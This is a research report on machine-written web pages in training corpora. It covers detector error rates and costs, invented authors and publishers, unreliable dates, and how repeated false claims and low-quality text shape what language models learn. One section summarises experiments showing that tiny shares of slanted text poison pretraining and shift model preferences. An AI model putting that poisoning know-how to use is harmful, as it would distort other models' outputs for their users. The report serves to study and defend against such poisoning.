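The errors would be common on the best-connected sites, where open Pangram wrongly flagged 7.9% of old pages in English. If 11.6% of the pages there are machine-written, almost half of the pages it removed would be human-written. Pages that mix English with another language would be wrongly removed even more often, since their false positive rate is 28.5%.

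New language models are a bigger problem for open detectors. In September 2026 the website builder Wix overhauled its software, and DeGenTWeb flagged none of the 67 sites that He and Govindan then made with it. The new sites had a median Binoculars score of 0.97, compared with 0.86 for the older Wix sites. The best open alternative missed about 43% of the new sites.

The team also rewrote seven sites with each of nine models from 2026. DeGenTWeb missed every site rewritten by Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol), and most of those rewritten by Claude Sonnet 5.5. It detected most or all of the sites rewritten by MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. A filter based on Binoculars would therefore remove text from some models but keep text from many of the most capable ones.

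The paid Pangram detector did much better. With its scores, DeGenTWeb identified all the new Wix sites, and it correctly classified every page in a sample of 660 Wix posts and 660 pages from 2014. The paper by He and Govindan does not report testing Pangram on the sites written by the nine newer models. Pangram is also weaker outside English, where Pangram 4 detected 71% of the machine-written benchmark texts in Visokay's study.

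Pangram's false positive rate is harder to determine. Graphite found that Pangram flagged 1.8% of articles dated before ChatGPT's release, while Visokay's team found two flags in 20,100 pages. The difference may arise because Graphite relied on the date in each article's markup, and a publisher can backdate a new article or have a model rewrite an old one without changing its date. Visokay's pages were already in Common Crawl's archive before 2022, so nobody could have altered them since. The true rate is therefore probably well below 1.8%.

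Cost is the main obstacle to using Pangram, the paid detector. He and Govindan estimate that classifying 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000 with Pangram and about $300 with Binoculars on a rented processor. At 15 pages per site, Pangram costs about 6.7 cents per page and Binoculars 0.02 cents. The August 2026 snapshot has roughly 1.2 billion pages with usable text, so checking them all would cost about $80 million with Pangram and $240,000 with Binoculars. A large customer could presumably negotiate a lower price.

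Even a perfect detector would not show a builder whether a page is accurate. Dolezal and colleagues had 50 people check factual claims from their sampled pages, and months with more machine-written text did not have a higher share of false claims. This is weak evidence, because the test compared monthly averages rather than machine-written pages with human-written ones, but it gives no support for treating machine authorship as a sign of error. A filter that removed every flagged page would discard a clinic's carefully checked advice along with the Leafwise article.

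The paid detector makes more sense for finding large farms. Checking 15 pages on each of the 18 sites that share an advertising account would cost about $18, while checking all 290,000 of their posts would cost more than $19,000. A builder could then inspect the flagged sites by hand before removing them. This approach doesn't work for small sites. Only 9% of the 1.3 million sites that He and Govindan first drew from Common Crawl had 15 suitable pages, so a builder would have to judge the rest on less evidence.

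## Invented authors, dates and publishers

When a site has too few pages for a detector to judge, a corpus builder could look at its page metadata instead. Whoever publishes a page fills in most of these fields and can put anything in them, so a named author, a recent date and a known publisher don't show that an article is trustworthy.

### Who fills in each field

Some metadata comes from the crawler, which records the address and time of each fetch. The builder's own software adds assigned metadata, such as a language label or a quality score.

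| Field | Who sets it | How someone could check it | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Publisher | Compare it with the article | In the training text if the extractor keeps the headline |
| Description | Publisher | Compare it with the article | Usually lost |
| Author | Publisher | Research outside the page | In the training text if the byline survives |
| Published and modified dates | Publisher or its software | Compare them with archived captures | In the training text if the date line survives |
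| Canonical address | Publisher | Visit the address | Usually lost |
| Site name | Publisher | Look up registration records | Sometimes in the training text |
| Schema.org markup | Publisher | Research outside the page | Lost unless the builder asks for it |
| Address and time of the fetch | Crawler | Compare them with other archives | Often stored beside the text |
| Language, topic, quality score | Builder's software | Have people label a sample | Often stored beside the text |

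The description is a short summary for search results and link previews. The canonical address is the one the publisher names as the main version when the same text appears at several addresses. Schema.org is a shared vocabulary for labeling pages, for example as a news article by a certain author, and publishers often put these labels in the JSON-LD block. No step that turned the Leafwise article into tokens checked the publisher's fields against outside evidence.

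Honest metadata can be confusing too. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported an investigation for NPR, the American public radio network, and local stations republished the story. Three of the copies have these fields:

| Field | Las Vegas station | Abilene station | Kentucky station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site name | NPR Las Vegas | KACU 89.5 | WUKY |
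| Author tag | Empty | Link to a profile | Link to a profile |
| First publication time | 09:00 | 09:00 | 09:00 |
| Second publication time | 02:00 UTC | 04:00 UTC | 05:00 UTC |
| Canonical address | npr.org | npr.org | npr.org |

The times in the fourth row are the local times in the three places at 09:00 UTC, so the stations' software probably recorded local time and labeled it as UTC. The same mistake would change the date of a story published near midnight. A builder who identified publishers by site name would also count three for Huo's story, although the canonical address shows only one.

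Two author fields on the same page can also disagree. The investigation *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) lists both reporters in its general author field but only Christian in a field for an analytics service. Inconsistent metadata is therefore a poor sign of fabrication. A content farm's software can easily fill in every field the same way, as it did with Dr. Marsh's name on the Leafwise page.

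### Authors who do not exist

The 18 sites that share an advertising account each cover a narrow subject, such as eggs, and have between 8,358 and 26,316 posts. He and Govindan found that each site has one fictitious author, with an AI-generated portrait and a generic biography. A person writing one post every working day, about 250 a year, would need 33 years to fill the smallest site and 105 to fill the largest.

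A dataset builder could count the posts under each byline and flag any with more than one person could write. This would also flag bylines such as "Staff" or the name of a news agency, and a farm can avoid it by inventing more names. Interlochen Public Radio (2026) describes Prism News, a Michigan site that publishes two to six stories a day under nearly 40 bylines, none of which belongs to a real person. That is an average of only one story per name every 7 to 20 days. The site uses AI to copy and rewrite other outlets' work, and the company behind it runs more than 200 such publications.

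Some publishers disclose that their authors are invented. Gold reports in *A national network of local news sites is publishing AI-written articles* that the local news network Hoodline puts a tiny "AI" badge next to bylines such as "Sarah Kim". An extractor could keep the name and drop the badge, especially if the badge is an image. A model would then train on the same text as if the publisher had disclosed nothing.

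Other invented authors come with faces or credentials. Harrison Dupré (2026) describes fake chefs and home cooks, including an imitation of the actress Emily Blunt, in *Recipe Scammers Are Using an AI-Generated Emily Blunt as a Slop Puppet*. The best-documented false credentials come from Brown Brothers Media, a company that buys established news sites and fills them with AI-generated articles. Harrison Dupré and Christian counted many thousands of these articles a month.

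One of the company's purchases was Space Daily, a site more than three decades old. In *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, Tangermann (2026) found two invented experts there. "Dr. Katherine Chen" supposedly spent fifteen years designing systems for deep space missions, and "Dr. James Whitfield" supposedly researched aerospace medicine at the European Space Agency. The agency has no record of Whitfield. NASA declined to comment, but its website does not mention Chen.

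Brown Brothers Media then admitted that until May 2026 its sites had used bylines that did not belong to real people, some with false credentials. This admission is unusually strong evidence, because in most cases an outsider can show only that an author has left no trace elsewhere, which is also true of many real people.

The company says it began removing or correcting the older articles in May. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company deleted many more after reporters started asking questions, and had stopped publishing, at least for a while, by the end of September. But deleting a page does not remove it from snapshots that Common Crawl has already made. A builder who uses an older snapshot could still get Chen's articles, with no sign that the publisher has disowned them.

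Pages with accurate metadata can also quote invented people. *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026) describes "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", a supposed therapist from Cyprus who appeared in the media more than 30 times within a few months. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, removed her after her details turned out to be false. Her online profiles all led back to a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits.

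The headline of Waugh's article states as fact that she is AI-generated, but the article reports only that her photograph and much of her output appear to be AI-generated, and that the trade magazine Press Gazette could not verify that she exists. A builder who kept only the headline would lose that uncertainty.

A filter that favors well-known outlets would keep the articles that quote Nicolaou. Text extraction would also keep her name, because it is in the body text rather than a byline. One of these articles, on the benefits of sunlight, seems to have appeared on both Tom's Guide and Yahoo, so a corpus could contain her advice more than once.

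### Publishers that pose as newspapers

Huo's story is itself about invented publishers. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarizes the investigation of 37 websites that mostly promote Democratic candidates. Ten pose as local news outlets, each promoting one candidate for Congress. The Kalamazoo Beacon, for instance, labels its pages as news articles in their source code, but all 16 of its stories are about the same candidate.

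Registry and certificate data exposed the network. The sites were all set up on September 15, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. A publisher can write anything on a page but cannot edit these outside records, so they are much better evidence. They suggest that the sites have a common operator, though NPR could not identify it.

NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions, and ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers. Google's Gemini never cited the network. NPR asked each question only once, so another run could give different counts. But when NPR later repeated one question five times, ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time.

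These results don't show that the news label misled ChatGPT, which may have cited the sites for other reasons. The sites allow a long list of AI crawlers, and many of their articles consist of questions and answers, which may suit a chatbot. A lack of other coverage could matter too, since ChatGPT cited the network for all five of the city council candidates that one of its sites covered. Publishing the same pages with and without the label would be a better test. The experiment also concerns pages that a chatbot finds while answering, not pretraining, although sites that allow AI crawlers could end up in training data too.

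A publisher can also borrow a real newspaper's name. The California Courier does this without disclosing its apparent Republican ties, according to The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* (2026).

### How common are invented authors?

A builder cannot use these cases to estimate what share of bylines is false, because reporters chose sites that already looked suspicious. Larger counts have the same weakness as NewsGuard's. Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French, but does not count their bylines.

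An audit would need a random sample of pages, because sampling names would give an author with 26,316 posts the same weight as an author with one. Suppose checkers look up the named author on each of 400 pages and find that 300 are real and 20 are invented, but cannot settle the other 80. The share of pages with invented authors is then between 5% and 25%. Sampling error widens this range by only a few points at either end, so checking the unsettled cases more thoroughly would help more than drawing a larger sample.

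### Old addresses with new contents

A page's URL is harder to fake than its byline because the crawler fetched the page from that URL. But a domain can get a new owner, as Space Daily's did, or its existing owner can start publishing generated text.

He and Govindan looked up the history of the machine-written sites in their Bing results. Of these, 1,669 had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. The table shows how many had been unused or inactive, compared with other sites.

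| History in the Internet Archive | Mostly machine-written sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five addresses archived before ChatGPT, apparently unused | 19.5% | 1.6% |
| At least five addresses archived, but none in 2020–2022 | 13.7% | 4.2% |

HackySackGame.com, for example, had only a placeholder page in 2013 and later hosted injury advice. A history like this is a useful warning but isn't enough to justify removing a site. If one in ten old domains were mostly machine-written, about 39% of the domains with either history would be, so a filter that removed them all would be wrong about most of them.

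The other two-thirds of the machine-written sites had no such gap. On 883 of them, He and Govindan compared pages archived before and after ChatGPT's release. The detector Binoculars flagged 5.4% of the earlier pages and 65.3% of the later ones as machine-written. Some pages could be identified without a detector. After the release, every car-maintenance guide on RAMIndustries.com began with a stray marker like those language models put before HTML code.

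Sites that switched also seem to have published faster. Among sites that the Internet Archive captured regularly in 2020–2022, the median machine-written site had 2.3 times as many newly archived addresses after ChatGPT's release as before. The median for other sites was 0.7 times. If a site's output suddenly jumps, a builder could recheck the site from that date, though hiring more reporters might cause the same jump.

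The date matters most to model developers who put the web address next to each document during pretraining, because a model could then associate generated text with the reputation that the site's earlier writers earned.

### Labels that software assigns

Assigned metadata comes from software rather than the publisher, but it can also be wrong. Common Crawl labels pages with the languages it detects. He and Govindan found no English in the main text of 7.9% of 50 million pages from 2020 to 2026 that Common Crawl had labeled as containing English. Labeling errors explain only some of these cases. Other pages load their text through scripts that the crawler does not run, so an extractor finds little text.

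An assigned label can also repeat something the publisher made up. In work by He and Govindan, a language model sorted sites into categories based on sample pages and their metadata. A builder who used a similar method to find expert advice might well get the Leafwise article, because the labeling model's input would include a doctor's name.

Suppose real experts wrote 500 pages in a corpus and another 500 are credited to invented experts. If the labeling model marks 90% of each group as expert advice, half of the pages with that label have invented authors. A test using only pages by real experts would not reveal the problem, since the model gets 90% of those right. Labeling more pages would not help, because the model would keep making the same mistake.

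### How software guesses a page's date

Since most pages have no clear publication date, researchers often have software infer one. He and Govindan used Htmldate, a program that looks for date fields in the page's header and for date elements elsewhere in the HTML. If these don't yield a date, the program searches the rest of the page for anything that looks like one.

That search can pick up the year in a copyright notice or a date from the site's template. Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026), a Greek news story about the Brown Brothers investigation, has June 16, 2026 at the top of the page and October 5 in its header. The June date cannot be right, because the investigation came out in September, but a program that relied on visible text could easily choose it.

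He and Govindan discarded 2.5% of pages because their dates came from copyright notices or were later than Common Crawl's capture of the page. The true error rate is probably higher, because comparing dates with captures can't detect a false date that is earlier than the capture. If a crawler fetched the Leafwise article on November 10, a publication date of November 20 must be wrong, but a date in 2019 that the owner made up would pass the check.

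Publishers also have reasons to make old pages look new. Readers may prefer the more recent of two answers, and search engines rank recent pages higher for some searches. Changing the date takes little effort, and some publishing software does it whenever somebody saves the page. "Updated November 3, 2026" could mean that the owner of Leafwise Daily fixed the watering schedule, replaced a photograph or changed only the date.

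A dataset builder with captures of a page from before and after the supposed update can compare them. If only the date line differs, the text is no newer than before. Htmldate cannot make this comparison because it processes one capture at a time. He and Govindan also set it to return the date of last modification, which is the date a publisher refreshes.

Wrong dates probably made the switch to machine-written text look less common than it was. He and Govindan counted a site as having switched if the 75th percentile of Binoculars scores for its later pages was below the 25th percentile for its earlier pages. Refreshing dates moves old human-written pages into the later group, and backdating moves generated pages into the earlier one. Both bring the two groups' scores closer together, so wrong dates alone would make the 14.0% figure too low.

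### Effective knowledge cutoffs

Developers often publish a knowledge cutoff for a model, which is roughly when its training data ends. The model's information about a subject can be older than that. In *Dated Data* (2024), Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues use the term "effective cutoff" for the date that best matches a model's knowledge of a particular source.

Researchers estimated a model's effective cutoff from dated versions of the same documents, such as successive versions of Wikipedia articles. For each version, they measured the model's perplexity, e^(L/n), where L is the total loss over the version's tokens, which is the quantity pretraining reduces, and n is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the effective cutoff is the date whose versions have the lowest perplexity overall.

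Effective cutoffs often differed from the ones developers reported. Cheng and colleagues found two causes in open training corpora. New Common Crawl snapshots contain a lot of old text, and duplicate removal often misses older versions of a document that differ slightly from the current one.

The models they tested are now old, but the same thing can happen in any corpus that combines many snapshots. Suppose an article changed in 2025, and a corpus includes 20 snapshots with the old version and four with the new one. If the builder removes duplicates only within each snapshot, as FineWeb's builders did, all 24 captures can stay. The model then trains on the old version five times as often as the new one.

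Giving recent pages more weight would help only if their dates were right. A refreshed page has a new date but old facts, so a dataset builder who relied on stated dates would give those facts extra weight. The date a crawler first captured each version of the text is a safer guide to its age, because the publisher cannot change that date afterward.

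## How low-quality pages change what a model knows

A model can learn false claims from low-quality pages, especially on subjects where few pages give the right answer. Copies make a claim look better supported than it is. A content farm's mistake can appear more often in a corpus than the correct answer, just as an old version of an article can appear more often than the new one. Low-quality pages can also do harm even if they contain no false statements, because they use up training steps and storage that a model needs for useful facts.

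These effects need different remedies. Removing duplicates keeps repetition from making a claim look better supported than it is, but leaves false claims that appear only once. Fact-checking would catch those claims, but it would keep accurate pages that are useless.

### One mistake on ten pages

Suppose 14 pages in a corpus contain the words "In winter, water a snake plant every three". On four of them, by gardeners who wrote independently, the next word is "weeks". On the other ten, the Leafwise article and nine copies of it, the next word is "days". If the model gives "days" a probability of q and "weeks" the rest, its total loss on that word is

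$$-10 \ln q - 4 \ln(1-q).$$

The loss is lowest when q is 10/14, or 71%. A model that gave the correct answer an 80% chance would have a loss of 17.0 instead of 8.4, so training pushes the model toward the mistake. Software that always picks the most likely word would then answer "days" every time.

If duplicate removal removes all nine copies, one wrong page and four right ones remain, and q falls to 20%. If it misses three copies, q is 50%.

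Ten unrelated mistakes would do less damage because they would probably differ. If the ten wrong pages were split evenly among five wrong answers, each wrong answer would have a probability of 14%, and "weeks" would be the most likely word at 29%.

This calculation assumes that a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested that assumption by training models from scratch on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, and in another every error on a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov then measured how much probability the models gave the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced frequencies would score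 50%.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters rated the correct solution as more likely in 59.0% of comparisons. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. In a separate experiment with 3 billion parameters, the shares were 56.6% and 49.3%. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions instead of half, models rated the false solution as more likely in 72% of comparisons. When it supplied 80%, they did so in 90% of comparisons.

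Correct answers therefore have an advantage over scattered errors, but usually none over a consistent error. When only 20% of the solutions were correct and the rest contained random errors, the model still gave the correct solution 36% of the probability. One consistent error, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, did lose probability to the correct answer, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

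The rest of a corpus probably helps a model less with facts than with math. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic from other problems, but it can't infer how often to water a particular plant from other text. When Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia text, so that every "France" became "Japan", the models rated the true paragraph as more likely only 46–49% of the time.

A model can favor facts from formal, correctly spelled text, which would help content farms because generated filler is usually both. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, further trained a finished Llama 2 model on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. The model favored newspaper-style text over social media style in 60.7% of comparisons, and correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5%. Repetition can also sway a model that reads conflicting sources in its prompt. *Whose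 Facts Win?* (2026) found that telling models to consider credibility and repetition reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

### How junk slows the learning of useful facts

The most detailed measurements of junk's effect on stored knowledge come from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Because they drew the values at random from lists of known length, they could calculate how much information a biography holds. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, which gives

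$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \times 2) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits.}$$

The place of work adds nothing, since it follows from the employer.

An exposure is one appearance of a fact during training, in any wording. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. At 1 bit per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters holds roughly 2.1 million biographies.

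Allen-Zhu and Li then made only one-eighth of the training text useful and filled the rest with junk. In most runs, the junk was biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people. They kept the number of exposures to each useful fact the same, so a run with junk took eight times as long. In some runs they also put a special token at the start of every useful biography, as a dataset builder might put "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia article. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the losses they reported, taking capacity without junk as exactly 1 bit.

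| Junk | Source token | Exposures to each useful fact | Bits per parameter | Biographies stored by a 100-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100 | 1 | 2.1 million |
| 100 million people | No | 100 | 0.05 | 105,000 |
| 100 million people | No | 300 | 0.33 | 700,000 |
| 100 million people | No | 600 | 0.67 | 1.4 million |
| 100 million people | No | 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.6 million |
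| 100 million people | Yes | 100 | 0.5 | 1.1 million |
| 100 million people | Yes | 300 | 1 | 2.1 million |
| 1,000 people, repeated | No | 100 | 1 | 2.1 million |

With 100 exposures, junk reduced the stored knowledge by a factor of 20. Longer training recovered much of this, but even with 1,000 exposures, junk reduced the stored knowledge by more than 60% from the 2 bits per parameter that the model would have stored without it. The 1,000-exposure run with junk also took 80 times as much training as 100 exposures without junk.

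The junk did this through its constant stream of new names and dates, which slowed the learning of the facts that did recur. It did not fill the model with useless facts. In the examples that Allen-Zhu and Li give, each person in the junk appeared 0.2 times or less on average, too rarely for the model to learn anything about them.

Junk about the same 1,000 people caused no loss, because a model needs only about 48,000 bits to store all their biographies. The exact copies described earlier did cause harm, but the wording of these biographies kept changing, so the two findings are consistent. This result suggests that a content farm's copies and its original filler cause different problems. Forty versions of the Leafwise article take up little capacity but give a false claim extra support, while forty thousand articles full of different invented names, dates and prices are closer to the random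 junk.

The source token reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and with 300 exposures the loss disappeared. The model could learn from the training text alone that facts after the token come up again and are worth storing. But the token marked every useful biography and no junk, while a real web address can cover both useful pages and junk, as Space Daily's does.

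### Facts that appear too rarely to be learned

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, longer training made up for much of the damage. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that longer training can fail to do so when the other text is real. They mixed synthetic biographies with FineWeb-Edu and tested models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

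A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of its training text, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, given 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% of the text and 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. With biographies at 20% of the text, the smaller model's accuracy was still near zero after extended training that showed it each biography about 3,000 times.

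Gu and colleagues explain the sudden change as competition for capacity. Random junk contains no patterns worth learning, but web text has grammar, common phrases and facts of its own, which a model can use to reduce its loss. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + AM^(−α), where A, C and α are constants. One more bit spent on web text then lowers the loss by about αAM^(−α−1). A bit spent on a fact lowers it by f, the frequency with which training calls for that fact. When facts are a small part of the mixture, storing one is worthwhile only if

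$$f > \frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

The threshold falls as models grow. In an experiment with biographies of varying frequency, it was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of about 1.15, close to the 1.28 that the theory predicted. A model ten times as large can therefore learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. The team found a similar trend in Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each fact appears on the web. Those estimates are rough, but the trend makes it less likely that the threshold exists only for synthetic text.

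Because of this threshold, a model can learn more from fewer facts. When Gu's team kept only 56% of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated those more often, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from near zero to 39.8%. Keeping 62.5% left it near zero.

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, reached a similar conclusion on Wikipedia. They found that accuracy drops below what a model's capacity allows when the training data contains more facts than the model can hold, and drops further when some facts are much more common than others. They used the training loss to select data with fewer facts and more even frequencies. A model with 110 million parameters memorized 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities from the selected data as it did from the full dataset, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset. *How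 much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that once a model is full, the total it memorizes stays constant, so a dataset ten times as large leaves a tenth as much for each item.

Studies of ordinary text also link frequency to recall. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the frequency of a fact strongly predicted whether a model could recall it, across languages and from early in training. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) compared models trained on the same set of about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and found that they differed little on frequent facts but a lot on rare ones.

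These frequency counts are weak evidence of whether the text was right. *From Data to Knowledge* counted a fact whenever its subject and object appeared in the same sentence, even if the sentence didn't state the connection between them.

For an obscure plant, the correct schedule might appear on so few pages that a model never learns it. If a content farm publishes the wrong schedule on hundreds of pages, that version could pass the threshold, and the model would learn only the wrong answer. This is a prediction from the theory, since none of these experiments used content farm pages.

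### When training contradicts what a model already knows

A false claim may have less effect if a model has already learned the truth. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) took finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on true and false versions of 52 facts, such as the capital of France and the atomic number of gold. They wrote each version in many styles, from news to forum posts.

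When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. When half were false, they gave it 27–33% of the time, and when 90% or more were false, they gave it more than 55% of the time. Typically, 25–35% of answers matched neither version, so when half the statements were false, the models still gave the correct answer somewhat more often than the false one. Their earlier training seems to have favored the correct answer only slightly.

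The changes were often sudden. When every statement was false, answers visibly shifted after about 100,000 tokens. Common, concrete facts also changed more than specialized ones, so wide support in the original training data may not protect a fact. But this training text contained only statements about the chosen facts. In an ordinary corpus, false pages about gold would be a tiny part of the text, and true ones would keep appearing.

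### Slanted text in a realistic mixture

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested much smaller shares in pretraining itself. They trained models from scratch on web text with very small amounts of added text that favored one of two rivals (Citroën or Renault, Boeing or Airbus, Pfizer or Moderna). They gave each model pairs of new statements that differed only in which name came out ahead, and recorded how often the model assigned the favored name a higher probability.

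Models trained without the added text chose the favored name 52–55% of the time. The table shows by how many percentage points the added text raised this figure, before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example conversations so that it follows requests. The conversations contained none of the slanted text.

| Parameters | Before tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
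|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Slanted text making up one token in 100,000 moved the largest model by 11 points. Ten times as much moved it by 19 points, and a hundred times as much had no further effect.

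At the lowest share, larger models shifted more, but this doesn't prove that size makes a model easier to sway. Graf's team trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on 20 times as much slanted text as the smallest. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built to study memorization, varies model size and corpus size separately. Its results show that a model memorizes the same inserted text less well when that text is diluted in a larger corpus.

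Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. At the highest share, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The team tested only 20 new statements for each pair of rivals, so the remaining two or three points could be chance. The table covers text laid out as a conversation. With unlabeled text, which is more like an ordinary web page, the largest model shifted by 18.2 points at the highest share, but none of that shift remained after tuning.

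A content farm could reach the lowest of these shares. If the 290,000 posts on the 18 sites that share an advertising account were as long as the Leafwise article, they would total about 350 million tokens, or 0.002% of a corpus the size of FineWeb. But those posts cover many subjects, while all of Graf's added text made the same point. The experiment also concerned opinions on which the models had almost no initial preference, so it may overstate how easily the same amount of text could change what a model says about a well-known fact.

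State media are a real example of many outlets repeating one message. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual successor. They make up 17.8% of the Uyghur web text, but a much smaller share in most other languages. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six linked studies, including pretraining experiments and tests of commercial models. In those tests, the models described governments more favorably in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

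That comparison shows only a correlation, since such languages differ in many other ways. The team's summary in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, acknowledges that none of the six studies could prove the claim alone. But together with Graf's controlled experiment, the studies make it likely that coordinated text already affects models' output.

### The "brain rot" experiments

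Junk might also damage more general abilities. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four finished models on posts from Twitter (now X). They defined junk in two ways. The first used length and engagement, so a junk post had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while a control post had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. The second used content, with a language model sorting posts into junk and high quality. Its labels agreed with human judges 76% of the time.

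The team varied the share of junk while keeping the amount of text about the same, then briefly instruction-tuned each model. The table shows scores out of 100 for Llama 3 8B. The science questions are at grade-school level, and in the long-text task the model must find the most common words in a long passage.

| Share of junk | Science, reasoning first (engagement) | Science, direct answer (engagement) | Long text (engagement) | Science, reasoning first (content) |
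|---|---|---|---|---|
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 47.5 | 91.8 | 77.2 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 46.2 | 83.7 | 76.6 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 46.2 | 83.3 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 43.4 | 61.8 | 77.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 44.5 | 62.7 | 77.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 41.6 | 52.3 | 67.7 |

Popular short posts did the most damage, and the damage generally grew with their share of the training data. A model trained on a mixture with 20% junk did almost as well as one trained on no junk. When the team defined junk by content, even 80% junk did not lower the science score.

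The results are better evidence of a change in how the model answers than of a change in what it knows. Training on popular short posts lowered the science score by 14.9 points when the model was supposed to reason first, but by only 4.6 points when it answered directly. On the reasoning test, the junk-trained model gave no reasoning in 84% of its wrong answers. Because its training posts were very short, it may simply have learned to write short answers.

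Xing's team argues that the model learned more than a bad habit from the junk. Asking it to criticize and correct its own answers made the errors worse, although criticism from a stronger model helped. After instruction tuning on almost five times as many tokens as the junk, its science score was still 17.3 points below the original model's. This is good evidence that the change is hard to reverse with general-purpose training text, but it doesn't show what changed inside the model.

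The experiment also differs from pretraining on a web crawl. All the posts came from one social network, and each model trained on only about 1.2 million tokens of them, after its original training had ended. Text that a model trains on last can have an unusually large influence, while in pretraining the same posts would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. Content farms publish a different kind of junk from these posts. The Leafwise article is about 1,200 tokens long, which is far too long to count as junk under the engagement rule, and it would have counted as control text if nobody had liked or shared it.

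## What happens when models train on model-written pages

A language model wrote the Leafwise article, and a model that trains on it may later write pages for other content farms. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of usable pages now contain machine-written text, so new models train partly on the output of older ones. Repeating this can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy from one generation of models to the next. Researchers can easily produce collapse in laboratory experiments, but the web differs from them, most importantly in how much human-written text remains in the training data.

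### How variety disappears

The simplest example uses numbers instead of text. It starts with n numbers drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely the numbers spread. Each round fits a new bell curve to the current numbers, using their mean and their average squared distance from that mean, then draws n new numbers from the fitted curve for the next round.

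The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so each fit makes the variance too small by an average factor of 1 − 1/n. After t rounds, the expected variance is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t.$$

With n = 100, an average of about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. Most runs end with less than that, because a few runs with a large variance raise the average. The median is about 13%.

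Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when computing the variance removes this bias and keeps the expected variance at 1. But the median variance still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds, because the random errors compound. For example, if one round halves the variance and another raises it by half, 75% is left. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance eventually falls to zero even with the correction.

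Rare subjects can vanish within one round of training. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain plant, and each model trains on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of the first 1,000 mentions the plant is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, later models have no text about the plant to learn from. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

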